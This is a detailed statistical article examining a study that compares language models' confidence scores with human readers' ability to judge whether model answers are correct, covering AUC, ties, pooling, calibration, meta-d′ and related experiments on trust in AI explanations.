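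Part of the reason is that the two judges erred in different directions. GPT-4o was underconfident. Its answers were spread evenly over P(True) from 0 to 1, so if the scores had been perfectly calibrated, about half of the answers would have been right, but in fact 63% were. Steyvers and colleagues also report an "overconfidence error", a variant of the ECE that counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy and gives more weight to those with high confidence:

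OE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × conf(Bₘ) × max(0, conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ))

This was 0.008 for GPT-4o, compared with an ECE of 0.141, so hardly any of its error came from overconfidence. For its readers it was 0.084, with an ECE of 0.165. Multiplying by confidence can only make a bin's contribution smaller, so overconfidence must account for at least half of the readers' error. The ECE ignores direction, so the model and its readers had similar values even though the model's scores were too low and the readers' ratings were often too high.

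The trivia participants had a much lower ECE than the multiple-choice participants, but they may not have been better judges. More of the answers they saw were right (63%, compared with 55% and 50%), and habitually giving high ratings raises ECE less when more answers are right. Their AUC of 0.592 was no better than the other two groups', which supports this reading.

### From preprint to journal article

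Steyvers and colleagues posted the first version of their preprint in January 2024. They queried GPT-3.5 between August and October 2023, and PaLM2 in January 2024. They also tried two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, but left them out because the explanations were unsatisfactory. The preprint describes three experiments with 240 participants in total, 40 for each model in each experiment. All three used MMLU questions.

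The baseline results for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 are identical to three decimal places in the preprint and the article. The article lists 41 and 39 participants in these two groups and the preprint lists 40 and 40, but both total 80. The article therefore reports the original measurement for these models, not a replication.

The trivia study was the main addition to the article. In the preprint, the researchers had listed their reliance on a single dataset and a single type of question as a limitation, which the GPT-4o results partly address. Steyvers and colleagues say in the article that it is still unclear whether the findings extend to longer open-ended questions. Such questions make up much of what people use chatbots for, but an answer of several paragraphs can be partly right, so neither a single probability nor a count of right and wrong answers fits it well.

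Experiment 2 is also larger in the article, with 60 participants instead of 40 for each multiple-choice model, and it adds a third type of explanation that contains only the answer and a statement of how sure the model is. Longer explanations made people more confident in the article's combined data for all three models, whereas in the preprint length generally made no difference to their confidence in GPT-3.5's answers. The preprint's third experiment moved to the article's supplement.

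By then, the discrimination gap had become one of the two main measures, although UC Irvine's announcement still opened with the finding that people generally overestimate the models' accuracy. The researchers' data and code are public, so others can recompute the gap by different methods without recruiting new participants.

### What is missing for newer models

All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and no one appears to have published a repetition of Experiment 1 with models from 2025 or 2026. More recent studies cover only one side of the comparison, either people or models.

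*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* reports how well 33 models' confidence separated their correct answers from their incorrect ones on as many as 1,500 MMLU questions each. The AUC was 0.765 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.649 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.582 for GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in that family. If GPT-5.4's readers had an AUC of 0.59, as readers did in the earlier experiments, the discrimination gap would be only about 0.06. But these scores come from verbalized confidence, while GPT-3.5's 0.751 came from token probabilities. They show only that less information about its own mistakes reaches the number GPT-5.4 writes down, not that GPT-5.4 has less of that information than GPT-3.5 had. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses the AUC to evaluate the confidence models state in their own answers.

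*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether AI answers were correct after seeing different kinds of explanation. The paper defines "false trust" as the share of answers people judged correct that were actually wrong. Reasoning traces and explanations written after the fact both led people to accept more answers. False trust was very high when the explanation argued only for the answer, and lowest when it argued both for and against it. This fits the results for default explanations, which also defend whatever answer the model chose.

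However, false trust isn't a substitute for an AUC, because it depends on how many answers were wrong. Someone who accepts every answer has a false trust of 10% if a tenth of the answers are wrong and 50% if half of them are, but shows no discrimination in either case. The experiment also has no measure of model confidence to compare with the human judgements, so it can't measure the gap.

Repeating Experiment 1 exactly would now be difficult because its first step requires token probabilities, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not provide for their current models. Researchers could use a downloadable model, or accept verbalized confidence and give up the direct comparison with the older AUCs. They would also need harder questions, because current models get most MMLU questions right and an AUC based on a handful of wrong answers is very uncertain. But harder questions are harder for readers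 to check, so human AUC could fall even if the new models' explanations were no more misleading than GPT-3.5's.

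## What a near-chance human score means

Steyvers and colleagues describe the participants who read default explanations as "only slightly better than random guessing". For those who read GPT-3.5's explanations, the AUC was 0.589. This means that, given 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, a typical participant would rank the correct answer higher in about 59 pairs, compared with 50 for a coin toss and about 75 for the model's own confidence.

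The tables in Salgado (2018), *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, convert these AUCs to the same values of d as before, 0.32 for the readers and 0.96 for the model. If ratings of correct answers and of incorrect answers each have a standard deviation of 20 points, a d of 0.32 means that correct answers get about 6 points more than incorrect ones on average. At a d of 0.96, they get about 19 points more. Someone using the best possible rating threshold to separate equal numbers of right and wrong answers would classify about 56% correctly in the first case and 68% in the second.

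The statistician Jacob Cohen, who introduced d, called 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. On that scale the readers fall between small and medium, and GPT-3.5's confidence is above large. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out that Cohen considered these thresholds arbitrary. Rice and Harris (2005) write in *Comparing Effect Sizes in Follow-Up Studies* that d also strictly requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts, and they recommend the AUC or a correlation for ratings that only give an order. A participant's step from 50 to 60 may not mean the same as a step from 80 to 90, so the AUC is the safer measure here, and d is mainly useful for picturing the size of the effect.

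### Small, but not absent

A score this close to 0.5 could come from people who know nothing about which answers are right. For someone who is purely guessing, the standard error of the AUC, ignoring ties, is

SE = √((N₊ + N₋ + 1) / (12 × N₊ × N₋))

A typical participant in the GPT-3.5 group rated 22 correct and 18 incorrect answers, so a guesser's AUC would have a standard error of √(41 / 4,752), or about 0.093. A score of 0.589 doesn't distinguish a single participant from a guesser, because it is less than one standard error above 0.5, and about one guesser in six would score at least that high by luck. Conversely, if all 41 participants had a true AUC of 0.589, about seven of them would score below 0.5.

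Steyvers and colleagues collected 40 ratings from each person, too few to identify reliably which participants, if any, were good at spotting wrong answers. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) shows how unreliable individual scores are with so few trials. Rahnev took large experiments in which people made simple two-way choices and rated their confidence, computed 17 measures of discrimination (including the AUC) separately for odd-numbered and even-numbered trials, and correlated the two halves. The average correlation was 0.42 with 50 trials and 0.86 with 100, and Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials for comparing individuals. The participants' average score can't show whether only some of them had the skill either, because it would be about 0.59 whether everyone had the same slight skill or a third of them scored 0.77 and the rest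 guessed.

The average is much more precise than any one score. Its standard error is about 0.015 (0.093 divided by the square root of 41), so the group is clearly above chance. By the same calculation, the averages for PaLM2's and GPT-4o's readers are between six and seven standard errors above chance.

This division assumes that participants' errors are independent. But about five people rated each answer, and a wrong answer with an unusually persuasive explanation could have fooled all five. Medical researchers have the same problem when several radiologists read the same scans. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes a model that allows readers' errors to be correlated for this reason. The model treats both the readers and the cases as random samples, so that the conclusions apply to new readers and new cases. Brain imaging studies usually ignore the equivalent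 variation between stimuli, and *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* found that standardized effects often shrank by half or more once the analysis included it.

In the worst case, everyone who rated the same answer would have given it the same rating. The 41 participants would then be equivalent to one reader who had rated all 350 answers, and the standard error for a guesser would be about 0.03. A score of 0.589 would still be about three standard errors above chance. Real participants agree less than that, so the true standard error is probably between 0.015 and 0.03. As groups, the participants therefore had some information about which answers were right.

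### Knowledge of the subject

The readers may have scored near chance because they did not know enough to check the answers, because the explanations contained few clues, or because they missed clues that were there. More than one of these reasons could apply.

Multiple-choice participants' own answers give some evidence of what they knew. They changed the model's answer in 18% of responses. On those questions, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so the changes slightly lowered their accuracy. Across both experiments, people who saw GPT-3.5's answers got 51% right compared with the model's 52%, and people who saw PaLM2's got 45% compared with 47%. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that participants had little ability to answer without the model. They also cite an earlier finding that online workers without specialist knowledge got 35% right on similar questions,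 where guessing would get 25%.

Participants still showed some knowledge in these results. Someone who rejects the model's answer can be right only if the model is wrong, which was true of 61% of the rejected answers. Participants were right on 33% of all the answers they rejected, so they must have found the correct option in about 54% of the cases where the model was wrong. Picking at random among the three remaining options would have found it in 33% of those cases. Participants were also more likely to reject the model's wrong answers than its right ones. The model was right on 39% of the answers they changed and about 52% of those they kept. Even so, they would have scored higher by accepting every answer.

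Some of this apparent knowledge may have come from the text. The figures include Experiment 2, in which the researchers sometimes told the model to sound unsure, and an unsure explanation could point to another option. One that GPT-3.5 wrote for the carts question ended by endorsing a wrong answer, D (linear momentum).

A simplified calculation shows how far a little knowledge would go. Suppose a reader can tell for certain whether an answer is right for a share k of the answers, gives those the highest or lowest rating accordingly, and guesses about the rest. The reader can rank a pair wrongly only when both answers are among the guesses, and then only half the time:

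AUC = 1 − (1 − k)² / 2

| Share of answers the reader can check (k) | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 9% | 0.59 |
| 13% | 0.62 |
| 30% | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.98 |

A reader who could check 9% of the answers would match the participants, and one who could check 30% would match GPT-3.5's own confidence. The online workers scored 35%, as people would if they knew roughly 13% of the answers and guessed the rest. By this formula, that much knowledge gives an AUC of 0.62, slightly more than the participants achieved. Knowledge alone could therefore account for the human score, even if the explanations didn't help. This estimate is rough, because people often half-know things and the GPT-3.5 questions the researchers selected were harder than the benchmark as a whole.

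If knowledge matters this much, participants who knew more should have discriminated better. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with a closing survey in which participants estimated what percentage of the questions on each topic they would get right. For each of the ten topics, they compared participants who estimated above 50% with those who estimated below it. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the two groups had AUCs of 0.600 and 0.579 and almost identical calibration errors (0.289 and 0.292). The PaLM2 participants showed no effect of expertise either.

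The researchers report a Bayes factor below 1 for the difference in AUC. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference, and a value below 1 means they fit no difference better. The researchers count only a value below one third as even moderate evidence for no difference, so "below 1" might mean that the data fit both possibilities almost equally well.

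The comparison is also a weak test of expertise, because it relies on people's own estimates of what they know. Someone who would get half of a set of four-option questions right, including lucky guesses, would know a third of the answers. The formula gives that person an AUC of about 0.78, but the participants who claimed to be at least that good scored 0.600. Many of them probably overestimated what they knew, although some may have had relevant knowledge and not used it. Few people claimed much expertise, with the median estimate ranging from 30% in topics such as high-school physics to 45% in topics such as high-school world history. The result shows that self-assessed knowledge didn't help, but real knowledge still might.

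### Information in the explanations

People who can't check an answer themselves depend on the explanation, and Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons to expect default explanations to sound much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. First, companies train chatbots on human preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so the training may reward text that is more convincing than it should be. Second, after a model generates an answer, it continues with text that fits, which produces an assertive case for that answer. The researchers compare this to choice-supportive bias, people's tendency to think better of an option after they have picked it. Their experiments don't test either hypothesis.

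In Experiment 2, the models' reasoning gave participants no measurable help in telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Participants' average AUC was 0.57 for responses that gave only the answer and a few words about how sure the model was, so they could discriminate slightly without seeing any reasons. Their average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations, which had a median length of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. The Bayes factor was 0.23, which is moderate evidence that the two conditions didn't differ.

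This is close to the ideal comparison, but the statements of sureness in Experiment 2 were unrelated to the model's actual confidence, so they probably added noise to the ratings in both conditions. Also, no group rated the answers without any explanation or statement of sureness. Such a group would show directly how much of the 0.589 came from the default explanations and how much from people's own knowledge or sense of which questions were hard.

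*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* included a group of people who saw only the solution. Only explanations that argued both for and against the answer helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones better than that group did. People who saw the model's reasoning trace accepted 75% of the correct answers but also 54% of the incorrect ones.

### Clues that readers missed

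Some default explanations contain clues, such as GPT-3.5's needless correction of "iron(III) nitrate". If many wrong answers came with contradictions like this, readers could have scored well above 0.59 without knowing any chemistry.

Steyvers and colleagues suspect that participants read superficially. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, which suggests that they treated length as a sign of quality. They had less than a minute for each question and, as far as the published procedure shows, their pay didn't depend on accuracy, so they had little reason to look for contradictions.

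But participants did pay some attention to the text. They gave much lower ratings when an explanation began with "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, the human AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. People from the same recruitment site, presumably with the same patchy knowledge, did better once the text contained an obvious and accurate cue. This suggests that readers can use information when it is stated plainly, though they may still have missed subtler signs, such as a step that doesn't follow.

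Finding out would require measuring how much the default explanations reveal about whether the answers are correct. Careful readers could check each explanation for contradictions and gaps, without looking up the answer, and rate how likely the answer was to be right. If their AUC was well above 0.59 and they knew no more about the subjects than the original participants, the participants had missed clues in the explanations. A similar AUC would mean there were few clues to find. The study's explanations and ratings are public, so this test wouldn't require new answers from models that are no longer current.

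Until someone runs that test, the best-supported account of the near-chance score is that participants lacked the relevant knowledge and the explanations were uninformative. Each makes the other more damaging. A chemist can judge a chemistry answer without clues from the explanation, and a reader who knows no chemistry could still do well if the explanation sounded less certain when the answer was wrong. The participants mostly had neither advantage. Careless reading may also have lowered their scores, but the results can be explained without it.

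### Experts, searchers and sceptics

The score of 0.59 describes members of the public who judged unfamiliar questions quickly, from the text alone, so it doesn't measure how well people in general can judge a chatbot. A chemist could dismiss "aluminum tribromide" at a glance, and by the formula above, someone who could check even half of the answers would have an AUC of about 0.88. The study didn't recruit specialists, so it didn't test whether they would do this well. They can also be wrong, or be persuaded by a good argument for a bad answer.

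The score is also weak evidence of how well people judge answers when they are free to look things up. Most of the trivia answers were only a few words long, and a search would settle many of them in seconds. The ban on looking answers up removed the most obvious way for an ordinary user to catch a mistake. A person who could verify 80% of the answers with a search engine would reach 0.98, although few users check that many.

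People can score near chance whether or not they trust the model. Someone who gives every answer a 10% chance of being correct has an AUC of 0.5, and so does someone who gives every answer a 95% chance. The overconfident multiple-choice participants were much closer to the second person. A warning that chatbots make mistakes might make people less overconfident, but it wouldn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones if it lowered their confidence in both equally.

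In practice, the AUC depends somewhat on how confident people are. When Rahnev recoded the ratings in three datasets to make average confidence higher or lower, the AUC tended to be higher in the high-confidence version, by about half a standard deviation. Those ratings concerned people's own decisions, so the effect may differ when people judge a model's answers. If the effect carries over, the participants' generous ratings would have raised their AUC slightly, so those ratings can't be the reason it was so low.

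## Whether the two scores are measured on equal terms

The discrimination gap is the difference between the models' AUC and the participants' AUC, so any difference in how researchers tested or scored the two groups becomes part of the result. Steyvers and colleagues computed the models' AUC over a whole question set, using finely graded probabilities. They computed the participants' AUC separately for each person, using ratings that people chose themselves. They also selected the questions based on the model's confidence, and the model judged its own answers while the participants judged answers that weren't theirs. Some of these differences widen the gap and others narrow it.

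### Credit for ties

If Steyvers and colleagues applied their formula as printed, which gives no credit for ties, the published gap is too wide. The lost credit would have come almost entirely from the participants' scores, because people's ratings tie far more often than token probabilities do.

The size of the error would depend on how many pairs tied, which the article does not report. Half credit would raise a person's AUC by half the share of tied pairs. If a participant used k different ratings equally often, for right and wrong answers alike, one pair in k would tie. Starting from the published 0.589 for GPT-3.5's readers, this gives:

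| Ratings in use | Tied pairs | Human AUC with half credit | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.76 | about 0 |

Real participants don't use all the ratings equally often. Steyvers and colleagues note that they tend to give high ratings, which creates more ties than equal use would. A correction of 0.05 or more is therefore quite possible if the software used the printed formula.

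The researchers probably didn't calculate the scores with the printed formula, which gives no points for ties. They describe their method as the Mann–Whitney approach, which normally gives half a point for a tie, and they treat 0.5 as chance. Under the printed formula, a guesser who used ten ratings equally often would average 0.45, so 0.589 would be well above guessing, yet the researchers call it only slightly better. This evidence is indirect, because the article doesn't state how ties were scored. The analysis code, which the researchers deposited on the Open Science Framework (identifier y7pr6), would settle the question. Until someone reports what that code does, or recounts the pairs from the public ratings, the size of the gap is less certain than its three decimal places suggest.

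Withholding credit for ties could also penalize models. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and GPT-5.2 wrote 95 in 42% of cases. A study that compared stated confidence like this with human ratings, and gave no credit for ties, could underestimate the gap if the models repeated numbers more often than the people did.

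### Averaging over people

Each participant's AUC comes from 40 answers, and the model's comes from 350 (or 336 for trivia). The smaller sets make individual scores noisier but don't raise or lower them on average, because an AUC is an average over pairs and each multiple-choice participant saw roughly the same mix of topics and confidence levels as the full set contained. If the researchers had computed the model's AUC on each participant's 40 questions and averaged the results, they would have got about the same value as on the full set.

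Steyvers and colleagues averaged individual AUCs, which was a better choice than pooling everyone's ratings into one set. Pooling can lower the human AUC because people use the scale differently, a problem that can't arise with a single model. Suppose one reader gives 90 to every right answer and 80 to every wrong one, while another gives 60 and 50. Each has an AUC of 1. But if they rated equal numbers of right and wrong answers and someone pools their ratings, the second reader's right answers, at 60, rank below the first reader's wrong ones, at 80. A quarter of the pairs are now in the wrong order, and the AUC is 0.75. Pooling would therefore probably have given a larger gap between people and models.

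Actual data show how much the choice can matter. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, had people and chatbots answer questions and rate their confidence in their own answers. The researchers computed the human AUC both ways in each of five studies:

| Task | Answers per person | Pooled AUC | Average of individual AUCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting American football results | 12–16 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
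| Predicting Oscar winners | 9 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Guessing what a sketch depicts | 20 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| General trivia | 22 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Trivia about an unnamed university | 30 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

If pooling had lowered AUC by 0.05 for GPT-3.5's readers, as it did in the two trivia studies, their AUC would have been about 0.54 and the gap about 0.21.

However, the individual averages in this table may be too high. Cash and colleagues computed their curves with pROC, a package for the statistical language R. By default, pROC uses the data to set whether high or low scores count as signs of a positive case. According to pROC's *Frequently asked questions*, this setting pushes the average AUC above 0.5 even for randomized data. A participant whose true score was 0.4 could come out at 0.6. If the software reversed every score below 0.5, people guessing at random on only nine predictions each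 would average about 0.66, close to the 0.68 in the Oscar study.

The spread of the scores suggests that low ones were reversed. In the football study, the individual AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.11, but chance alone should produce about 0.15 with so few predictions per person. Reversing scores below 0.5 would narrow the spread by moving them above 0.5. If Cash and colleagues left the default reversal on, pooling lowers the AUC by less than the table implies.

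The same fault would be serious in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. With such reversals, people who guessed on all 40 of their ratings would average 0.57, almost as high as the participants' 0.589. But Experiment 2 makes such reversals unlikely. Its participants averaged 0.54 on long explanations, with about 13 ratings each, and reversals would have raised even guessers' average to about 0.63.

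### Several readers of one answer

About five participants rated each answer, so the researchers could also have averaged those five ratings and computed one AUC from the averages. One person's rating contains a good deal of noise, such as a misreading or a moment of generosity, and averaging cancels some of it. If d is the distance between right and wrong answers in one reader's ratings, and ρ is the correlation between two readers' ratings among answers that are all right or all wrong, the distance for the average of n readers is

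dₙ = d × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

For GPT-3.5's readers, d is 0.32. With five readers per answer, the formula gives:

| Correlation between readers (ρ) | AUC of the averaged ratings | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

The correlation between participants on individual answers is unknown. Steyvers and colleagues report average correlations between participants of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.34 for the three models in Experiment 2, but each participant's data consisted of nine averages, one for each combination of stated confidence and length. Those correlations show that people reacted similarly to the wording, but give little evidence of whether they suspected the same answers.

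Averaging the judgments of several readers would separate correct answers from incorrect ones as well as GPT-3.5's confidence does only with at least nine readers whose errors were entirely unrelated. If the correlation between readers' errors (ρ) were above 0.11, no number of readers would be enough, because averaging doesn't remove the error when a persuasive wrong explanation misleads most of them. A crowd would therefore narrow the gap but probably not close it.

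Whether to average reviewers' ratings depends on how the gap will be used. People deciding whether to believe a chatbot usually read its answer on their own, so the AUC for individual reviewers is the relevant one. An organization that could afford five reviewers per answer should expect a smaller gap than the published one.

### Selecting questions by the model's confidence

The even spread of confidence in the selected questions changed the models' own AUCs:

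| Model | AUC, full set | AUC, selected questions | Published gap | Gap if only the model's AUC returned to its full-set value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.78 | 0.751 | 0.162 | 0.19 |
| PaLM2 | 0.73 | 0.746 | 0.144 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.781 | 0.189 | 0.26 |

An even spread of scores can lower the AUC because it includes many answers of middling confidence. Answers that a calibrated model scores at 0.5 are wrong as often as they are right, and the score can't separate the two groups. A perfectly calibrated score spread evenly from 0 to 1 has an AUC of 5/6, or about 0.83. If it is spread evenly from 0.25 to 1, the possible range with four options, the AUC is about 0.77. GPT-3.5's AUC of 0.751 on the selected questions is close to that. The AUC can be much higher when calibration is good and most scores are near 0 or 1.

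The selected sets also differed from the full ones in their subjects (for multiple choice) and their graders (for trivia), which may explain part of the shifts in AUC.

The last column of the table is not a corrected gap, because the participants never rated the full sets. They might have done better there as well, since a more natural mix would include more questions that are easy for everyone. For GPT-4o, the human AUC would have to rise from 0.592 to 0.66 to keep the gap at its published size, which is possible but untested.

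Another objection is that the researchers chose questions to cover the range of the model's confidence, not the participants'. This guaranteed variation in the model's confidence but not in people's ratings. If the researchers had instead chosen answers that drew an even range of human ratings, the human AUC might well have been higher. The effect on the models' AUCs seems to have been small. Selection raised PaLM2's AUC by less than 0.02 and lowered those of the other two models, so it can't have produced a gap of 0.14 to 0.19 by inflating the models' scores.

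Grading can also affect an AUC. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tested four small open models on trivia and other factual questions, and later found that the automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers. It tended to miss answers contained in longer sentences. With better grading, Mistral-7B's AUC fell from 0.855 to 0.792, and an inverse relation between accuracy and the quality of confidence largely disappeared. Human grading reduces this risk in the GPT-4o study. Any remaining random grading errors pull both AUCs towards 0.5, which makes the measured gap slightly too small.

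### Judging one's own answers

The model's confidence is a type 2 judgement, because it concerns the model's own decision. The participants had made no decision of their own when they rated the model's answers, so their task was closer to type 1.

A type 2 AUC depends on how good the judge is at the task. Steyvers and Peters describe most measures of this kind as "contaminated" by accuracy. To see why, suppose a task has two options, and the evidence on each trial is a number drawn from one of two bell curves, depending on which option is correct. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). An ideal observer chooses the option whose curve has its center closer to the number, and is more confident the further the number is from the midpoint between the curves.

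When the curves are far apart, correct choices usually come with numbers far from the midpoint. An error happens only if noise carries the number across the midpoint, and noise seldom carries it much further. Errors therefore come with low confidence. When the curves nearly coincide, right and wrong choices come with numbers at similar distances, and confidence can't separate them. For an ideal observer who faces the two options equally often, the arithmetic gives:

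| d′ | Share correct | Type 2 AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All four observers make perfect use of their evidence, so the differences in AUC come entirely from how much evidence they have.

Psychologists devised meta-d′ to correct for this. It is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that a real observer gave. Dividing it by the real observer's d′ gives the M-ratio, the proportion of the available information that the ratings reflect. Someone who is right 84% of the time with an AUC of 0.66 has a d′ of 2, a meta-d′ of about 1 and an M-ratio of one half, while someone with the same AUC who is right 69% of the time has an M-ratio of 1.

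*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) recommends the method for language models and applies it to GPT-5 and two others. One task was to detect whether a sentence was missing a "the". GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either of the other models, but its M-ratio was not clearly higher by the paper's criteria. An observer with twice the d′ and a similar M-ratio will have a higher AUC, so a reader who saw only the AUCs could mistake GPT-5's greater skill at the task for a greater ability to recognize its own mistakes.

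Servajean and Servajean acknowledge recent evidence that the correction is incomplete, because the M-ratio still depends partly on d′ and on how generous the ratings are. When Rahnev (2024) reviewed measures of metacognition, little was firmly known about their properties. A more important problem here is that meta-d′ requires a choice between two alternatives. Open trivia questions don't offer one, so Cacioli argues that d′ is undefined for them. A researcher can force the calculation by treating right and wrong answers as the two alternatives, but then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, and their ratio is near 1 regardless of how well the model judges its own answers. Dai and Wang also derive both quantities from confidence scores, so their M-ratios are open to this objection, though their AUCs are not. Cacioli notes that Rahnev (2025) reached a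 similar conclusion about tasks with more than two options, which would rule out the ordinary M-ratio for the four-option questions as well.

Accuracy doesn't determine the AUC across different models, either. In Cacioli's corrected trivia results, the least accurate of the four models (48% correct) had the highest AUC (0.847), and the most accurate (63% correct) had the lowest (0.760). The ideal observer's table describes what happens when a single judge gets more or less evidence, but two models can differ in many other ways.

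### What sharing the answers removes

In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the model and its readers judged the same answers, so a difference in the difficulty of the questions or the share of correct answers can't explain the gap. Cacioli's preferred alternative to meta-d′ divides the information that confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness, which depends only on the share of correct answers. That divisor would be essentially the same for GPT-3.5 and its readers, so the adjustment wouldn't change their order.

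The model and the readers judge the same answers with different knowledge. The model's confidence has to come from the same knowledge that produced the answer, so when flawed knowledge leads to an error, it also shapes the model's confidence in that error. Readers can draw on separate knowledge, which in principle favours them and makes the gap smaller, although most of these participants had little of it.

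The comparison should include the two judges' different knowledge if a user wants to know whether the model's score or a reader's impression is the better guide to whether an answer is correct. But the gap can't show whether models have better insight into themselves than people do, because the participants weren't assessing themselves.

Cash and colleagues' experiments address that second question, because people and chatbots each rated their own answers. The chatbots' scores came from verbalized confidence. Across 28 comparisons, counting pooled and individual AUCs separately, the chatbots discriminated better than people in 10, about equally well in 14 and worse in 4. The experiments found no consistent gap like the one between GPT-3.5 and its readers.

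These comparisons have the accuracy problem that shared answers avoid, and Steyvers and Peters point out that Cash and colleagues did not control for it. The general trivia study asked whether a true value was more or less than a given number:

| | Correct, of 22 | Average of individual AUCs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 0.55 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 0.66 |
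| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 0.57 |

People were right only slightly more than half the time, which left them little basis for telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Sonnet was right on nearly three quarters of the questions, and an ideal observer with that accuracy would have an AUC of about 0.70. Much of the gap between the two scores could therefore come from a difference in knowledge.

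Gemini's result doesn't fit this explanation, since Gemini did worse than a coin flip and still had an AUC of 0.62. One possible reason is that Cash and colleagues put the same 22 questions to each chatbot 100 times. A chatbot tends to repeat its answers, as they acknowledge, so a few questions on which Gemini happened to be confidently right could raise its AUC in all 100 runs. The result may not hold for other questions.

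The sketch study comes closest to comparing people and models on equal terms. People identified 12.4 of 20 drawings on average and ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, so accuracy can't explain a difference in discrimination. The pooled AUCs were 0.79 for people and 0.76 for ChatGPT, a difference that was not statistically significant. Averaging the individual AUCs put people ahead, 0.83 to 0.77.

These results differ from Steyvers and colleagues' mainly in the models' scores. On general trivia, people judging their own answers averaged 0.55, slightly lower than the 0.59 for readers judging GPT-4o's answers. Scores based on the chatbots' stated confidence averaged between 0.57 and 0.66, far below the 0.75 to 0.78 that Steyvers and colleagues obtained from token probabilities. The comparison is rough because the questions and most of the models were different, but it suggests that the gap depends heavily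 on measuring the model's confidence from its token probabilities.

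## How well people discriminate in other studies

Steyvers and colleagues asked people for a probability, but most other experiments record only whether people accepted or rejected a model's answer. A reader has to convert those results before comparing them with the original human AUC of about 0.59.

### One point on the curve

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments from the Wharton School with a total of 1,372 people. Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale.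 Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny.

In Study 1, 238 people had access to the chatbot and consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

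These two rates give a single point on the ROC curve, 0.798 across and 0.927 up. Joining it to the corners with straight lines gives an area that depends only on the share of right answers accepted, A₊, and the share of wrong answers accepted, A₋:

One-point area = (1 + A₊ − A₋) / 2 = (1 + 0.927 − 0.798) / 2 ≈ 0.56

Counting pairs of one right and one wrong answer gives the same result. People would accept only the right answer in 19% of pairs and only the wrong answer in 6%. In the other 75%, they would treat both answers alike, which earns half a point.

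This 0.56 isn't directly comparable to the 0.59 from the original study, because ratings can separate two answers that a person accepts, such as one rated 95 and another rated 60, while accept-or-reject data count them as tied. If confidence followed two bell curves with equal spread, the full curve through Shaw and Nave's point would have an area of about 0.67. If we assume only that higher confidence always means a better chance of being right, the area could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.82. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether its participants discriminated better or worse than those who read GPT-3.5's explanations.

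The task also differed in that participants typed their own solutions, so someone who reached the right answer independently counted as following the chatbot. The wrong answers were chosen to be tempting, so they may have been harder to reject than ordinary mistakes.

The other two experiments varied the conditions:

| Condition | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | One-point area |
|---|---|---|---|
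| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.53 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | 0.48 |
| Study 3, no payment for accuracy or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.54 |
| Study 3, payment for accuracy and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 0.67 |

Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit changed how selectively people followed the advice, but payment and feedback together did change it. Participants in the payment and feedback group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Since they received both, the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

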